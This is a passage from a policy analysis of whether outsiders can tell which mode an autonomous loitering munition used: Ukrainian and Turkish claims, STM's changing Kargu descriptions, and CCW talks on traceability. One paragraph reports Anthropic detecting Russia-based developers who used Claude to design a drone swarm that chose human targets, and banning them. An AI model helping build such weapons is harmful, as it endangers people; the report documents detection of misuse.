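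The later flight could show that two men were dead and a truck was wrecked, but not when they were hit or by what. The test took place during a Ukrainian counterattack in a heavily contested area, where artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers and destroying trucks. A flight shortly before the launch that showed the truck intact would have made the evidence much stronger, as would pictures of quadcopter fragments beside it or burn marks of the right size. Kokhanovskyy may know of such pictures, but the reports mention none.

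The reported result is also more modest than Kokhanovskyy's description. He told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," but the ten drones accounted for at most two soldiers and a truck. Nobody has explained what the other drones did. Some may have crashed, found nothing, or hit the same truck. UNIAN notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots. Kokhanovskyy also used the present tense, as if describing a routine product, although the reports describe a single test.

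RBC-Ukraine reports that his present company, Aero Center, had no part in the test, and that he moved there after legal restrictions stopped the earlier project. This suggests that he worked on that project, but the reports do not give his role or establish whether he saw the reconnaissance video. A developer who set up the software would be a good witness to which mode was used, but a much weaker one to the deaths.

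He also has an interest in the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against autonomous targeting at the final stage. His company is developing ALITA, an air defence system with 64 interceptor drones on 16 launch platforms, which two people are supposed to run. A story about autonomous drones that work in battle helps to sell such a system, even though an operator will give its final command. But he was admitting to something that the defence ministry prohibits and that could embarrass his government, which is a risky way to seek publicity. His account of how the drones operated seems more likely true than not, but the claim that they killed two soldiers needs better support.

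Kokhanovskyy is the original source for all the articles about the test. In its August article on Zaporizhzhia, Tom's Hardware stated the 2024 killings as fact in the same sentence as a claim by the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. A reader could easily think Fedorov had confirmed the killings, but the sentence does not clearly attribute the statement about them to him.

Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an army officer, said a person gives the final command to strike. That may be true of his own battalion in 2026, but it would not rule out a secret test by another unit two years earlier.

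### Fedorov's account of trials in Crimea

As defence minister for six months, until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in the summer of 2026, Fedorov could see official test reports that a contractor might not. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), an interview from 30 July, he described a Ukrainian drone that chooses targets by itself with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not put it into mass production. According to La Nación, the tests lasted several months, targeted fuel depots and military equipment, and caused no civilian casualties.

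Fedorov had run the ministry until shortly before the interview, so his statement is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account that Ukraine has such a weapon and has used it. It is also an admission about his own side, and it is hard to reconcile with the official position that a person makes the final decision. But Fedorov has campaigned for robotic warfare for years, and his reputation depends on its success. In the same interview, he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he joined a private company. These interests give him a motive to exaggerate how well the weapon performs and how safe it is. He has less motive to invent it, because officials still in the ministry could contradict him.

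Fedorov's remarks do not identify any specific strike. The Associated Press (2026) reported in August that Ukraine's summer campaign in Crimea had hit rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure. A fuel depot fire there could therefore have been started by an autonomous drone, a piloted one or one flying to preset coordinates. Russia holds the ground and any wreckage, so it could check his claim more easily than anyone else outside Ukraine. It has reason to publicise an illegal or reckless Ukrainian weapon, but little reason to show how much its engineers have learned from one.

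The claim about civilian casualties is the weakest part. A drone with no radio connection cannot show its owners who was standing beside a fuel tank. Ukraine would have to rely on satellite pictures, later reconnaissance flights or reports from people in Crimea, and any of these could miss a wounded worker. The public evidence supports only what Meduza wrote, that nobody had reported deaths from the attacks.

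Fedorov also did not explain what instructions the drones received. The software would determine much less of the target choice when picking a tank at a named depot than when searching a road for military equipment. The date and place of one strike, along with the search area and target classes the crew loaded, would show which kind of choice the drone made.

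## What manufacturers disclose about modes

Manufacturers of loitering munitions know which modes each weapon has and what it does when its data link fails. Outsiders studying the weapons' use in Libya and Ukraine have had to infer both from wreckage, testimony and a few sentences in a UN report. Manufacturers publish a lot about their products, but most of it is advertising, and it seldom includes the details investigators need.

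### A catalogue of 24 weapons

In April 2023 Bode and Watts completed a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states. Eight were Israeli and four American, and at least 16 states had acquired one or more of the 24. They chose weapons from leading producers, weapons from newcomers such as Turkey and Poland, weapons used in recent wars, and a few that never entered service. They left out Iran's Shahed family, partly because they lacked data. Because they selected the weapons deliberately, the catalogue's proportions don't describe the whole market.

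For their catalogue, Bode and Watts relied first, wherever possible, on manufacturers' brochures and defence ministry announcements, and then on the defence press, earlier catalogues and social media. The catalogue therefore largely records what manufacturers claim. In a later article for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts warned that such information tends to serve commercial interests.

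Bode and Watts described each weapon in words under three headings: autonomous attack, human control over targeting, and autonomous flight. Earlier researchers had scored weapons for autonomy instead; Heather Roff, for example, coded 18 capabilities across 284 weapon systems. The three headings separate functions that a single score would have merged, such as flying a route and choosing a target.

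All 24 weapons appeared to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop, and most could have their strike aborted, according to sources. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects, including the Kargu-2, two Switchblade models and Russia's KUB-BLA. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people.

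Bode and Watts concluded that the weapons they examined "appear to have a latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human intervention, though they could not verify this. Their count does not support so broad a conclusion, because they found recognition software in only eight weapons, a third of the catalogue, and such software may only suggest targets to an operator. Their list of eight also omits the Harpy, which can attack on its own without such software.

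The catalogue has no heading for link-loss behaviour, default settings or stored data.

### What makers mean by "fully autonomous"

Manufacturers often use the word "autonomous" for weapons whose targets a person selects. Elbit Systems, an Israeli company, said in one sentence that its SkyStriker is "fully autonomous" and that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The table compares wording that Bode and Watts collected up to 2023 with the settings the wording seems to describe.

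| Weapon and maker | Advertised wording | Setting it seems to describe |
|---|---|---|
| SkyStriker, Elbit Systems | "Fully autonomous", striking "operator-designated targets" | Person selects, weapon steers |
| Warmate, WB Group | "Fully autonomous attack mode" on a selected target | Person selects, weapon steers, if "selected" means by the operator |
| Switchblade, AeroVironment | The user designates a target and the weapon follows it if it moves | Person selects, weapon steers |
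| Drone40, DefendTex | "Will never be autonomous"; a human must authorise and confirm | Any setting that needs a person's approval |

The Harop belongs with the first three because its operator selects the target. The Harpy selects which radars to attack on its own, yet the adjective Elbit used for the SkyStriker would be strong enough to advertise it.

Wahid Nawabi, AeroVironment's chief executive, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". He was describing what the company could build, so the remark doesn't establish that any delivered Switchblade has such a mode. DefendTex's promise is firmer, but it covers the future as well as the present, and the company can keep it only if customers can't change the software.

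### How STM changed its description of the Kargu

STM advertised autonomous and manual modes for the Kargu-2 until at least 2020 and then began to stress operator control.

The phrase about modes originally described reconnaissance and was later extended to attacks. When STM presented the weapon in 2017, Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) reported that it performed "surveillance and reconnaissance missions in autonomous or manual modes". By June 2018, MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), which reproduces STM's product text, said that one person operates the weapon "in both autonomous and manual modes" against targets such as vehicles and people. It also listed an "autonomous and precise hit" among the features.

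A promotional video that STM released in April 2018 went further. Bode and Watts write that the drone in it appears to identify a stationary pick-up truck and then strikes it. But the video also advertised an ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which means that a person supplies the location. STM's early material therefore advertised automatic navigation, automatic detection and attacks on coordinates. It implied, but did not explicitly claim, that the drone could also choose a truck and attack it without a person's instruction.

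Individual words in these descriptions should not be given much weight, because the descriptions can contain mistakes. In the version published in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), a soldier can *carry* the Kargu "in both autonomous and manual modes", which makes no sense and is probably an editing error. STM's current web page lists the weapon's top dive speed as about 150 kilometres per second, which must also be an error.

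The UN report on Libya became news at the end of May 2021. In July, STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the company's autonomous drone technology was "mostly used for navigation purposes", but did not specify its other uses. STM's brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, which has an August 2021 timestamp in its file name, now described strikes as "fully performed by the operator, in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Its entry for the Kargu no longer mentioned two modes.

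The publicity over Libya is the most likely reason for the change, but STM also had a commercial reason. According to Janes, the company announced its first export order for the Kargu in July 2021, and foreign buyers may have wanted assurances about human control.

The August 2021 brochure also lists functions that are hard to reconcile with full operator control. The Kargu has an "Automatic Target Recognition System". A capability called KERKES lets STM's drones carry out missions "when RF communication is not possible", meaning without a radio link. A radio seeker for small drones offers both "automatic target selection" and "user-assisted target selection in the air". These functions could still be consistent with full operator control if a Kargu with the seeker waits for permission to attack, and if KERKES missions are either limited to reconnaissance or require the operator to lock on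 before the link fails. The brochure does not state whether these conditions hold.

Later documents are no more consistent. In 2021 STM used the same sentence about operator control for the Alpagu, its small fixed-wing munition. In a brochure timestamped June 2024, STM dropped that sentence and wrote that the Alpagu "can operate autonomously or with remote control". On its current web page, *KARGU*, STM still states that the operator performs every strike, but it also advertises a swarm that recognises objects and prioritises targets. A brochure timestamped May 2026 omits this general assurance and mentions man-in-the-loop control only for attacks on radio transmitters. STM probably cut the assurance to save space, since it remained on the website.

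### Whether the Kargu itself changed

The Kargu 2's hardware has developed since 2017, when Army Recognition gave it a range of 5 km and ten minutes in the air. STM now advertises 10 km and up to 30 minutes, and has added an armour-piercing warhead and software for diving onto a target when satellite navigation is jammed.

These are all additions. STM's brochures and web page do not mention removing or locking an autonomous attack mode, and they give no software version numbers. The new wording is compatible with three possibilities: the Kargu never had such a mode, STM removed it, or it is still there under another description.

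Trade publications have added to the confusion. STM's 2020 text stated that soldiers could eliminate threats without entering dangerous areas. Airforce Technology says that soldiers can destroy targets "without human intervention", which is a different claim and possibly a careless paraphrase of STM's. Army Recognition's *STM showcases rotary wing kamikaze drone Kargu at ADEX* (2022) repeated STM's old wording a year after the company had changed its brochure, so the date of a trade article is a poor guide to what a manufacturer was claiming at the time.

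The next table shows what STM discloses about three of its munitions in its recent brochures and on its web page. The Alpagut is a larger weapon that STM is developing with Roketsan, another Turkish company.

| | Kargu (2026) | Alpagu (2024) | Alpagut (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes named | Autonomous navigation; operator performs the strike | Autonomous or remote control | Weapon finds and evaluates a target, then attacks after user approval |
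| Link-loss behaviour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Target classes | Static or moving targets; radio transmitters, with the seeker | Fixed or moving targets | Air defences, radars, command centres, light armoured vehicles, people and others |
| Way to stop an attack | Abort and return home | Abort and self-destruct | Abort and self-destruct |
| Engagement records | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

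The Alpagut's entry is the most useful because STM describes the order of events. The weapon circles and identifies a target, the operator watches its video, and the attack follows "after obtaining user approval from the ground". A reader can tell from this that the mode requires approval. But STM also advertises the Alpagut's "fire and forget ability" without explaining whether that begins before or after the approval.

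STM lists the Kargu's return-home function beside mission abort, which suggests that an operator triggers it, but does not specify whether the drone also returns by itself if it loses its radio link.

### Why advertising overstates autonomy and denials understate it

Manufacturers have an incentive to describe their weapons' autonomy differently to buyers than to people scrutinising them. Bode and Watts cite evidence in a House of Lords report that companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who says the advertised autonomy often amounts to in-flight corrections towards a target a person has identified.

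The ambiguity of "autonomous" lets a company truthfully call a drone autonomous because it flies itself, then deny that it is an autonomous weapon because an operator picks the target. STM's assurance that the operator performs the strike is as ambiguous as the "final order" in Turkey's denial over Libya, since it might mean only that the operator presses a button to start a search. But a company whose customers insist on human approval has reason to advertise that approval and say little about a search mode it has switched off.

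Specific claims deserve more weight than slogans because buyers can test them, whereas no test could show whether a weapon follows a "principle". STM would have taken a commercial risk by listing "automatic target selection" in a specification table if the seeker could not select a transmitter by itself, so the entry is good evidence that it can. It is not evidence that a Kargu carrying the seeker attacks without an operator.

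### What suppliers can add

Companies that sell parts or software for weapons may have evidence that the weapon makers do not disclose. Ukrainian officials say they have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers in several kinds of Russian weapon. Nvidia says that it does not design the modules for military use and that they are not available in Russia, but it does not explain how these ones got there. It had earlier told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor found violating American export controls. In its 2026 statement, which appears in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, Nvidia is less specific about the consequences, promising "appropriate action" against customers who break the rules. It is more open about what it does not know, saying that second-hand Jetsons are widely available and that it "cannot track products after they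 are sold".

The Nvidia Jetson module found in a Russian S-71M missile could plausibly have reached Russia through resale. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022, a year before this Jetson model came out. Markings dated the module to March 2025, and Ukraine announced the find in August 2026, so a second-hand module would have had to be bought, resold, taken to Russia and installed within about 17 months. That is possible, but a distributor diverting new stock would fit the dates just as well. Nvidia's sales records might help trace the supply chain, but they could not show which mode a weapon used.

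A company whose product helps write the software can see much more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russia-based developers who used its AI model, Claude, while building software for a swarm of exploding drones. The design let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without human involvement. The developers tested it in simulation and loaded some code onto circuit boards. Anthropic judged that they were probably freelancers and not a state body, said it could not verify their claims of government funding, and banned their accounts.

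Anthropic's summary of the developers' conversations with its product is direct evidence of the mode they intended, which neither an advertisement nor a Jetson computer in the wreckage can provide. It does not show that such a drone has flown. Readers also have to rely on the summary because they cannot see the conversations. The company benefits from appearing vigilant, although it was also admitting that its product had helped people design a weapon. After it banned the accounts, it could no longer follow the project through them.

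### A minimum product disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit on one page, provided it named the software version and the date. It would need to cover six points:

1. **Modes present.** The maker should list every way in which the weapon can attack, including functions that it has switched off. For each one it should state who picks the object, and whether the attack needs approval or goes ahead unless someone vetoes it.
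2. **Default.** This is the mode in force when the crew turns the weapon on and changes nothing.
3. **Who can change it.** An operator might do so from a menu in flight, a commander might need a code before launch, or only the maker might be able to do it by installing new software.
4. **Link-loss behaviour.** The answer should cover a link that fails before anyone has chosen a target, after lock-on and during the dive. It should also give the delay before the weapon reacts.
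5. **Export variants.** The maker should state whether any of these answers differ between customers.
6. **What the weapon and ground station record.** The list should show whether they store the mode, the operator's commands, the link status and the images, and who can read them.

The most useful disclosure for an investigator would be whether a model has an autonomous mode. If the maker could show that it had none, the investigator could rule out autonomous use in every strike by an unmodified example. If the maker disclosed both supervised and autonomous modes, the investigator would still need evidence of which one was used in each strike.

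Export variants belong on the list because a weapon's name may cover several versions. In a video of a 2024 exercise, Janes identified a Kargu control unit by its Azerbaijani labels for "cancel" and "return". The buttons suggest that the crew could call off an attack, but they don't show whether the weapon needed the crew's approval or only allowed a veto. Yaylali reports in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* that an unnamed European NATO country will have the Kargu and Alpagu built into armoured vehicles. STM's *KARGUFPV Kamikaze UAV* advertises another version, which an operator controls through a fibre-optic cable. STM's public material on the Kargu partly answers the first point on the list and leaves the other five open.

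### Makers' objections

The strongest objection to disclosure is that it would help enemies develop countermeasures. An enemy who knew that a munition returned home two seconds after losing its link could easily send it away by jamming the link. One who knew its target classes could disguise vehicles, as Zaporizhzhia's defenders have tried to do with propane tanks. This is a good reason to keep exact delays and class lists out of brochures, but a weaker reason to hide whether a munition has an autonomous mode. Enemies can learn that by examining one that failed to explode, and makers already advertise such functions when they expect them to attract buyers.

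Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. They could give the six answers without revealing their code, training images or recognition methods, which are what a competitor would most want to copy.

A third objection is that the customer controls the weapon after delivery. The maker cannot vouch for what a crew selected in battle, or for software that an army has rewritten. But it can state what it delivered and which settings it let the customer change. If an army later modified the weapon, investigators could at least compare it with the maker's statement.

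Manufacturers could give the sensitive answers in confidence to an export regulator or to the buyer, and publish only the list of modes. A buyer could check the answers by testing the weapon before paying, and needs those answers for its own weapons review. A regulator could compare what a company told different customers.

Confidential disclosure works less well when the regulator and the maker answer to the same government. STM states in its 2024 brochure that Turkey's Defence Industry Agency is its majority shareholder, so STM's and the Turkish government's denials over Libya were not independent. A buyer whose forces have used the weapon may also prefer to keep its modes secret. People outside those governments would benefit only if a court or an inquiry could later obtain the disclosed information.

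## What states disclose, and what they have refused to promise

A manufacturer can state which modes a munition has, but only the force that launched it can state which mode it used in a particular attack. International law doesn't generally require that force to tell the public. States must check whether new weapons are lawful and investigate suspected war crimes, but they can do both in private. In 2026, governments in Geneva considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "traceable", which could have led armies to keep better records. According to Human Rights Watch, the report those governments adopted in September no longer included the word.

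### Reviews and investigations

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a munition with an autonomous mode, reviewers might ask whether its software can distinguish a fuel truck from a school bus where the army plans to use it. The review takes place before the weapon enters service, so it can't show which mode a crew later chose.

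The article doesn't require states to publish their reviews. A few have published their procedures, including Britain in a 2016 Ministry of Defence booklet and Australia in a 2018 paper for the Geneva expert group. These documents show who conducts a review and what the reviewers ask, but not what they concluded about a particular loitering munition. States usually keep such conclusions confidential, partly because publishing them could reveal a weapon's weaknesses.

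Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not, though the United States requires legal reviews under its own rules. Membership is a poor guide to practice. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate said in Geneva on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none. He called reviews "an emerging standard of international law". The next day Turkey asked the group to delete wording taken from Article 36 because it had not joined the protocol.

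Changes to an existing weapon are harder to deal with than new designs, because a software update could turn a munition that proposes targets into one that attacks them without altering any visible part. The draft of 3 September called for a review of such modifications. The American delegate said he could not accept that clause. Russia called apparently the same clause redundant, though the automatic United Nations transcript omits the letter identifying it. Brazil considered the clause "absolutely central" and recalled that the United States had earlier suggested other wording, so the American delegate may have objected more to the drafting than to the idea.

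Customary law also requires states to investigate war crimes their forces may have committed. A competent investigator would normally establish which mode a munition was in when it killed civilians, but the state can keep that finding secret. It may also announce only that it found no violation, which could be true in either mode. The duty to investigate may not arise if nobody suspects a crime, and uncertainty about the mode can make a crime harder to suspect.

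### National policies

After a disputed strike, governments often cite their policies. Policies on testing or procurement are little help in establishing what happened in one attack, but a rule that an operator must approve every target would be directly relevant if the crew followed it.

| State | Before a weapon enters service | In an individual attack | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
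| United States | Testing, legal review and senior approval for most autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" human judgement, without a general duty to approve each target | The published directive, but not most approvals or test results |
| Ukraine | Supports legal reviews and realistic testing | Officials say that a person makes the final decision | Public statements, but not operators' logs |
| Turkey | Reviews only as its own obligations require | A "final order", according to its former procurement chief | Public statements, but not operators' logs |
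| Russia | Sees no need for additional restrictions | Human control in a form that each state chooses | Very little, because the standard is undefined |
| Israel | Opposes the proposed route to binding rules | Its stance on a treaty doesn't settle this | Its diplomatic position |

The American directive mostly governs development and fielding. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The 2012 version also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not pick new targets by itself if communications failed. An investigator who recovered the software could test it against that rule. But the directive doesn't require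 the Pentagon to announce after a strike which mode was used, and the update ordered in June 2026 may change its terms.

The United States has been unwilling to make its domestic language an international standard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society account of the talks, records the American delegation's objection to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The delegation said the term was new and not required by humanitarian law. It wanted the group to spell out existing duties and specific measures for meeting them.

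In Ukraine, software routinely steers drones over the last kilometre after a pilot has locked on. This doesn't fit the frequent claim, taken literally, that Ukraine bars AI from the final stage of an attack, including the interception of enemy drones. If there is a bar, it more likely reserves the decision to strike for a person. The evidence for it is secondhand and comes from a drone maker that wants the restriction relaxed and officials who say that a person decides. Neither source quotes a law or an order, the wording of which would show whether the bar covers interceptors and allows exceptions for tests. Fedorov's account of trials in Crimea suggests that somebody made an exception or that the rule is narrower than officials imply.

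Ukraine's delegate did not mention a bar in his statement of 2 September. He said that human judgement and control "can vary depending on the circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with an absolute rule. But he was commenting on drafts about reviews, testing and accountability, so his silence doesn't show that no bar exists.

Turkey gave the most detailed account of what it would not promise. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said a few hours before the report's adoption on 4 September that Turkey could join the consensus if the text created no new legal obligations. She said that references to control and human judgement should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

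That reading leaves room for supervised modes in which a person approves a target and then loses the link. Turkey understood the text to allow autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and gave navigation and self-protection as examples. The wording could also cover a munition that searches for trucks in an area its commander has authorised. After the Libya report, Demir said that a final order works clearly in the Turkish system, but an outsider could not determine from that assurance which of these arrangements a crew had used.

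Russia accepts human control in principle but won't be tied to a particular form of it. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. If choosing a petrol station and a list of target classes before launch counts as control, Russia could say the Zaporizhzhia drone was under human control even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct. Nothing found in the wreckage could disprove that claim, because Russia has not committed to a definition of control.

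Reports from Geneva show more clearly what Israel opposes than what it requires of its own forces. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named Israel, Russia, the United States and India as the states mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations that year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, again listed Israel among the opponents in 2026. Israel's opposition to a treaty doesn't establish when an Israeli crew may send a Harpy to search by itself.

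### What happened to "traceable"

The Geneva group negotiated over a list of elements for a possible agreement. Two elements concerned records, at least indirectly. One would have required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, and the other dealt with investigations.

| Version | Traceability and explainability | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 18 December 2025 | Neither word appears | States must have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents |
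| Draft of 7 July 2026 | Both required, along with predictability and reliability | States must have effective mechanisms |
| Revised draft of 3 September 2026 | Traceability kept, explainability removed | Shortened to avoid interfering in internal matters |
| Report adopted in September 2026 | Both removed, according to Human Rights Watch | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

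Human Rights Watch wrote that the final version "removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability". That is a fair description of the change from the July draft. The August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, confirms that the July draft contained all four requirements and urges states to keep them. But the December draft from the GGE on LAWS did not contain those words, so the final report lost nothing on this point compared with that draft.

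The removal also happened in at least two steps. Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained on 3 September that explainability had disappeared from the revised draft, while traceability was still in it. Traceability must have been removed during the last day and a half. The chair's summary of the adopted report is consistent with this, since he told the preparatory meeting that states must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, but mentioned none of the four words.

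States didn't agree on what traceability meant. Britain's delegate said the term is "generally not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker". She said it means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. She proposed mentioning only explainability, which she thought clearer, but the chair's revised draft kept only traceability.

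The speaker from Nottingham University offered a definition that would have been more useful for investigating an attack: "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". A munition that met it would keep much of what belongs in an engagement record, including the camera footage and what the software did next. Because the CCW characterisation depends on capability, the requirement would arguably have applied to a dual-mode munition even when its crew approved every target. On Britain's reading, an army might have met the requirement with documents about how engineers trained the software, and still been unable to show who chose a particular truck.

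Under either definition, the army would have kept the records. The lost wording concerned what a state can find out about its own weapons, and would not have required it to tell others. It still matters for disclosure, because a state can't disclose which mode was used if nobody recorded it.

The clause on investigations also became weaker. The December draft required "internal" mechanisms, and the reporting it mentioned could have meant reporting to a superior officer. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine went further and argued that the duty to investigate "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state". Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out that duty. The chair sided with the more cautious delegations. He said the revised paragraph contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according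 to the United Nations transcript of 3 September.

The drafts encouraged states to be open about one thing, their legal reviews. The December text invited them to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain thought this was the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build states' confidence in each other's standards. Such exchanges might reveal that one army tests the autonomous mode separately while another tests only the mode it expects to use, but not which mode either army used in a strike.

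Austria's delegate later blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Neither identified who objected to traceability specifically. The chair had said only that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

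### Two more years of talks

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

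The compromise gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the group can also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, so its legal nature is undecided. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that, according to the conference's president, states settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

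This is more than states agreed to in 2021, when the previous review conference committed only to considering proposals over ten days of meetings. Support for new law has also grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of it in 2021 and 76 in favour of negotiations in September 2026. The ICRC cited 163 that had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. These figures measure different kinds of support, and the 163 may include states that do not want a binding agreement.

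Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention. If states can't agree to discuss compliance with rules they have already accepted, they are unlikely to agree soon to hand over records of individual drone strikes.

### Should states have to disclose the mode?

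Ukraine and Russia launch so many drones that a duty to make a public statement about each one would be unworkable. A narrower duty might apply when there is credible evidence that a loitering munition killed or injured civilians. The state that launched it would have to say whether a person approved the particular target, had time to veto the attack, or neither.

The main argument for this duty is that the force that launched a dual-mode munition may be the only party that knows which mode was used. Investigators might recover every part after a strike and still be unable to tell. The family of someone killed would then depend entirely on that force for the answer.

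Disclosure would also make other rules easier to enforce. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. With a dual-mode munition, compliance could depend on the crew's settings. An army that had used one autonomously against soldiers could claim that an operator had chosen each target, and the debris might not disprove it. States that want the ICRC's rules therefore need some way to learn which mode was used, or they won't know whether other states are complying.

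Disclosure could also help a government that is telling the truth. If Turkey could have released a log showing an operator approving a Kargu-2 strike in Libya, it would have had a far better answer to the UN experts than a general description of its chain of command.

Opponents of new rules reply that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, since humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. This argument has some merit, because the mode doesn't determine whether an attack was lawful. An operator can knowingly approve an unlawful strike on a bus, and a Harpy can lawfully destroy an enemy radar without human supervision. Armies also don't have to publish the fire orders behind every artillery shell, so they might reasonably ask why a drone's settings should be treated differently.

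But even if the rules are sufficient, investigators may not have the facts they need to apply them. A ban on indiscriminate attacks is of limited use to an investigator who can't find out whether to examine an operator's judgement or the testing of a program. With artillery, the investigator at least knows that people chose where to aim. The United States also observed during the September talks that some rules of war do depend on the technology, citing the CCW's own protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. It was arguing about the wording of another paragraph, but the point undermines the claim that autonomous weapons can't have their own reporting rule.

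Operational secrecy is a stronger objection. Even a one-word answer can help an enemy. If an army disclosed that it had used an autonomous mode in one town and operator approval in another, its opponent might work out where jamming had been effective. Many such answers together would show how the army's tactics were changing. Intelligence officers also worry that a detail that seems harmless may become useful to an enemy when combined with information from a captured radio.

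States could reduce this risk by disclosing later. The CCW's amended protocol on mines offers a precedent, since it requires forces to record where they lay mines and share the information after active hostilities end. The comparison is imperfect because mine records help clear weapons that can still kill people after a war, whereas disclosing the mode of a munition that has exploded would serve accountability. Waiting for hostilities to end would also work poorly in a war that lasts for years, because witnesses move away and armies overwrite their data. A fixed delay of a year or two would be better for investigators, though some of the software might still be in use.

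Confidential disclosure would protect more of the army's secrets. A court, an agreed inspector or a trusted humanitarian body could examine the settings and publish only whether a person had approved the target. Turkey's concern about source code would seldom arise, because the answer would usually be in the logs, not the program. Finding someone whom both the army and the victims trust would be difficult. A government-appointed inspector may reassure the government's allies but not the victims, and a foreign inspector may never get access.

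The hardest objection to answer is that states would comply unequally. If Ukraine admitted autonomous strikes that had killed civilians while Russia denied all of its own, Ukraine would draw the criticism, and Russia could use each admission as propaganda. States that expect this will either refuse a duty to disclose or answer as vaguely as they can.

Defenders of disclosure can point out that the laws of war generally bind an army whatever its enemy does, and that a specific lie is riskier than silence. Suppose a government claimed that an operator had approved a strike by a drone that had no receiver. An intact drone of the same model or a member of the launch crew could expose the claim as false. Without a duty to answer, the government could avoid making any claim that others could test.

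This reply works well for drones built without any means of supervision, but investigators can often identify the mode of such drones from the wreckage anyway. A false answer about a dual-mode munition would be far harder to expose, because its hardware is consistent with either mode. A bare statement of the mode would therefore be least reliable where outsiders need it most, unless the state also had to let someone examine a record of the attack that its own forces could not have altered afterwards.

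## Records that would let an outsider check the mode

Verifying a claim about the mode means testing it without relying on the word of whoever made it. This requires evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false, and that the claimant could not have altered to support it. If an army announces that an operator approved a strike, a second announcement does not verify the first, and neither does a log that the army's officers could have rewritten.

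### Designs, stockpiles and single attacks

To check a weapon's design, inspectors take an example apart and test its software to find out which modes it has. To check a stockpile, they visit depots and see whether the munitions there match the design. These checks usually don't show which mode a crew used in a particular attack, unless the design has no autonomous mode and the whole stockpile matches it.

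Nuclear arms control has relied heavily on checking designs and stockpiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. A dual-mode munition poses a similar problem because it looks the same in either mode, but its mode is a menu setting, which gives off no radiation for inspectors to measure.

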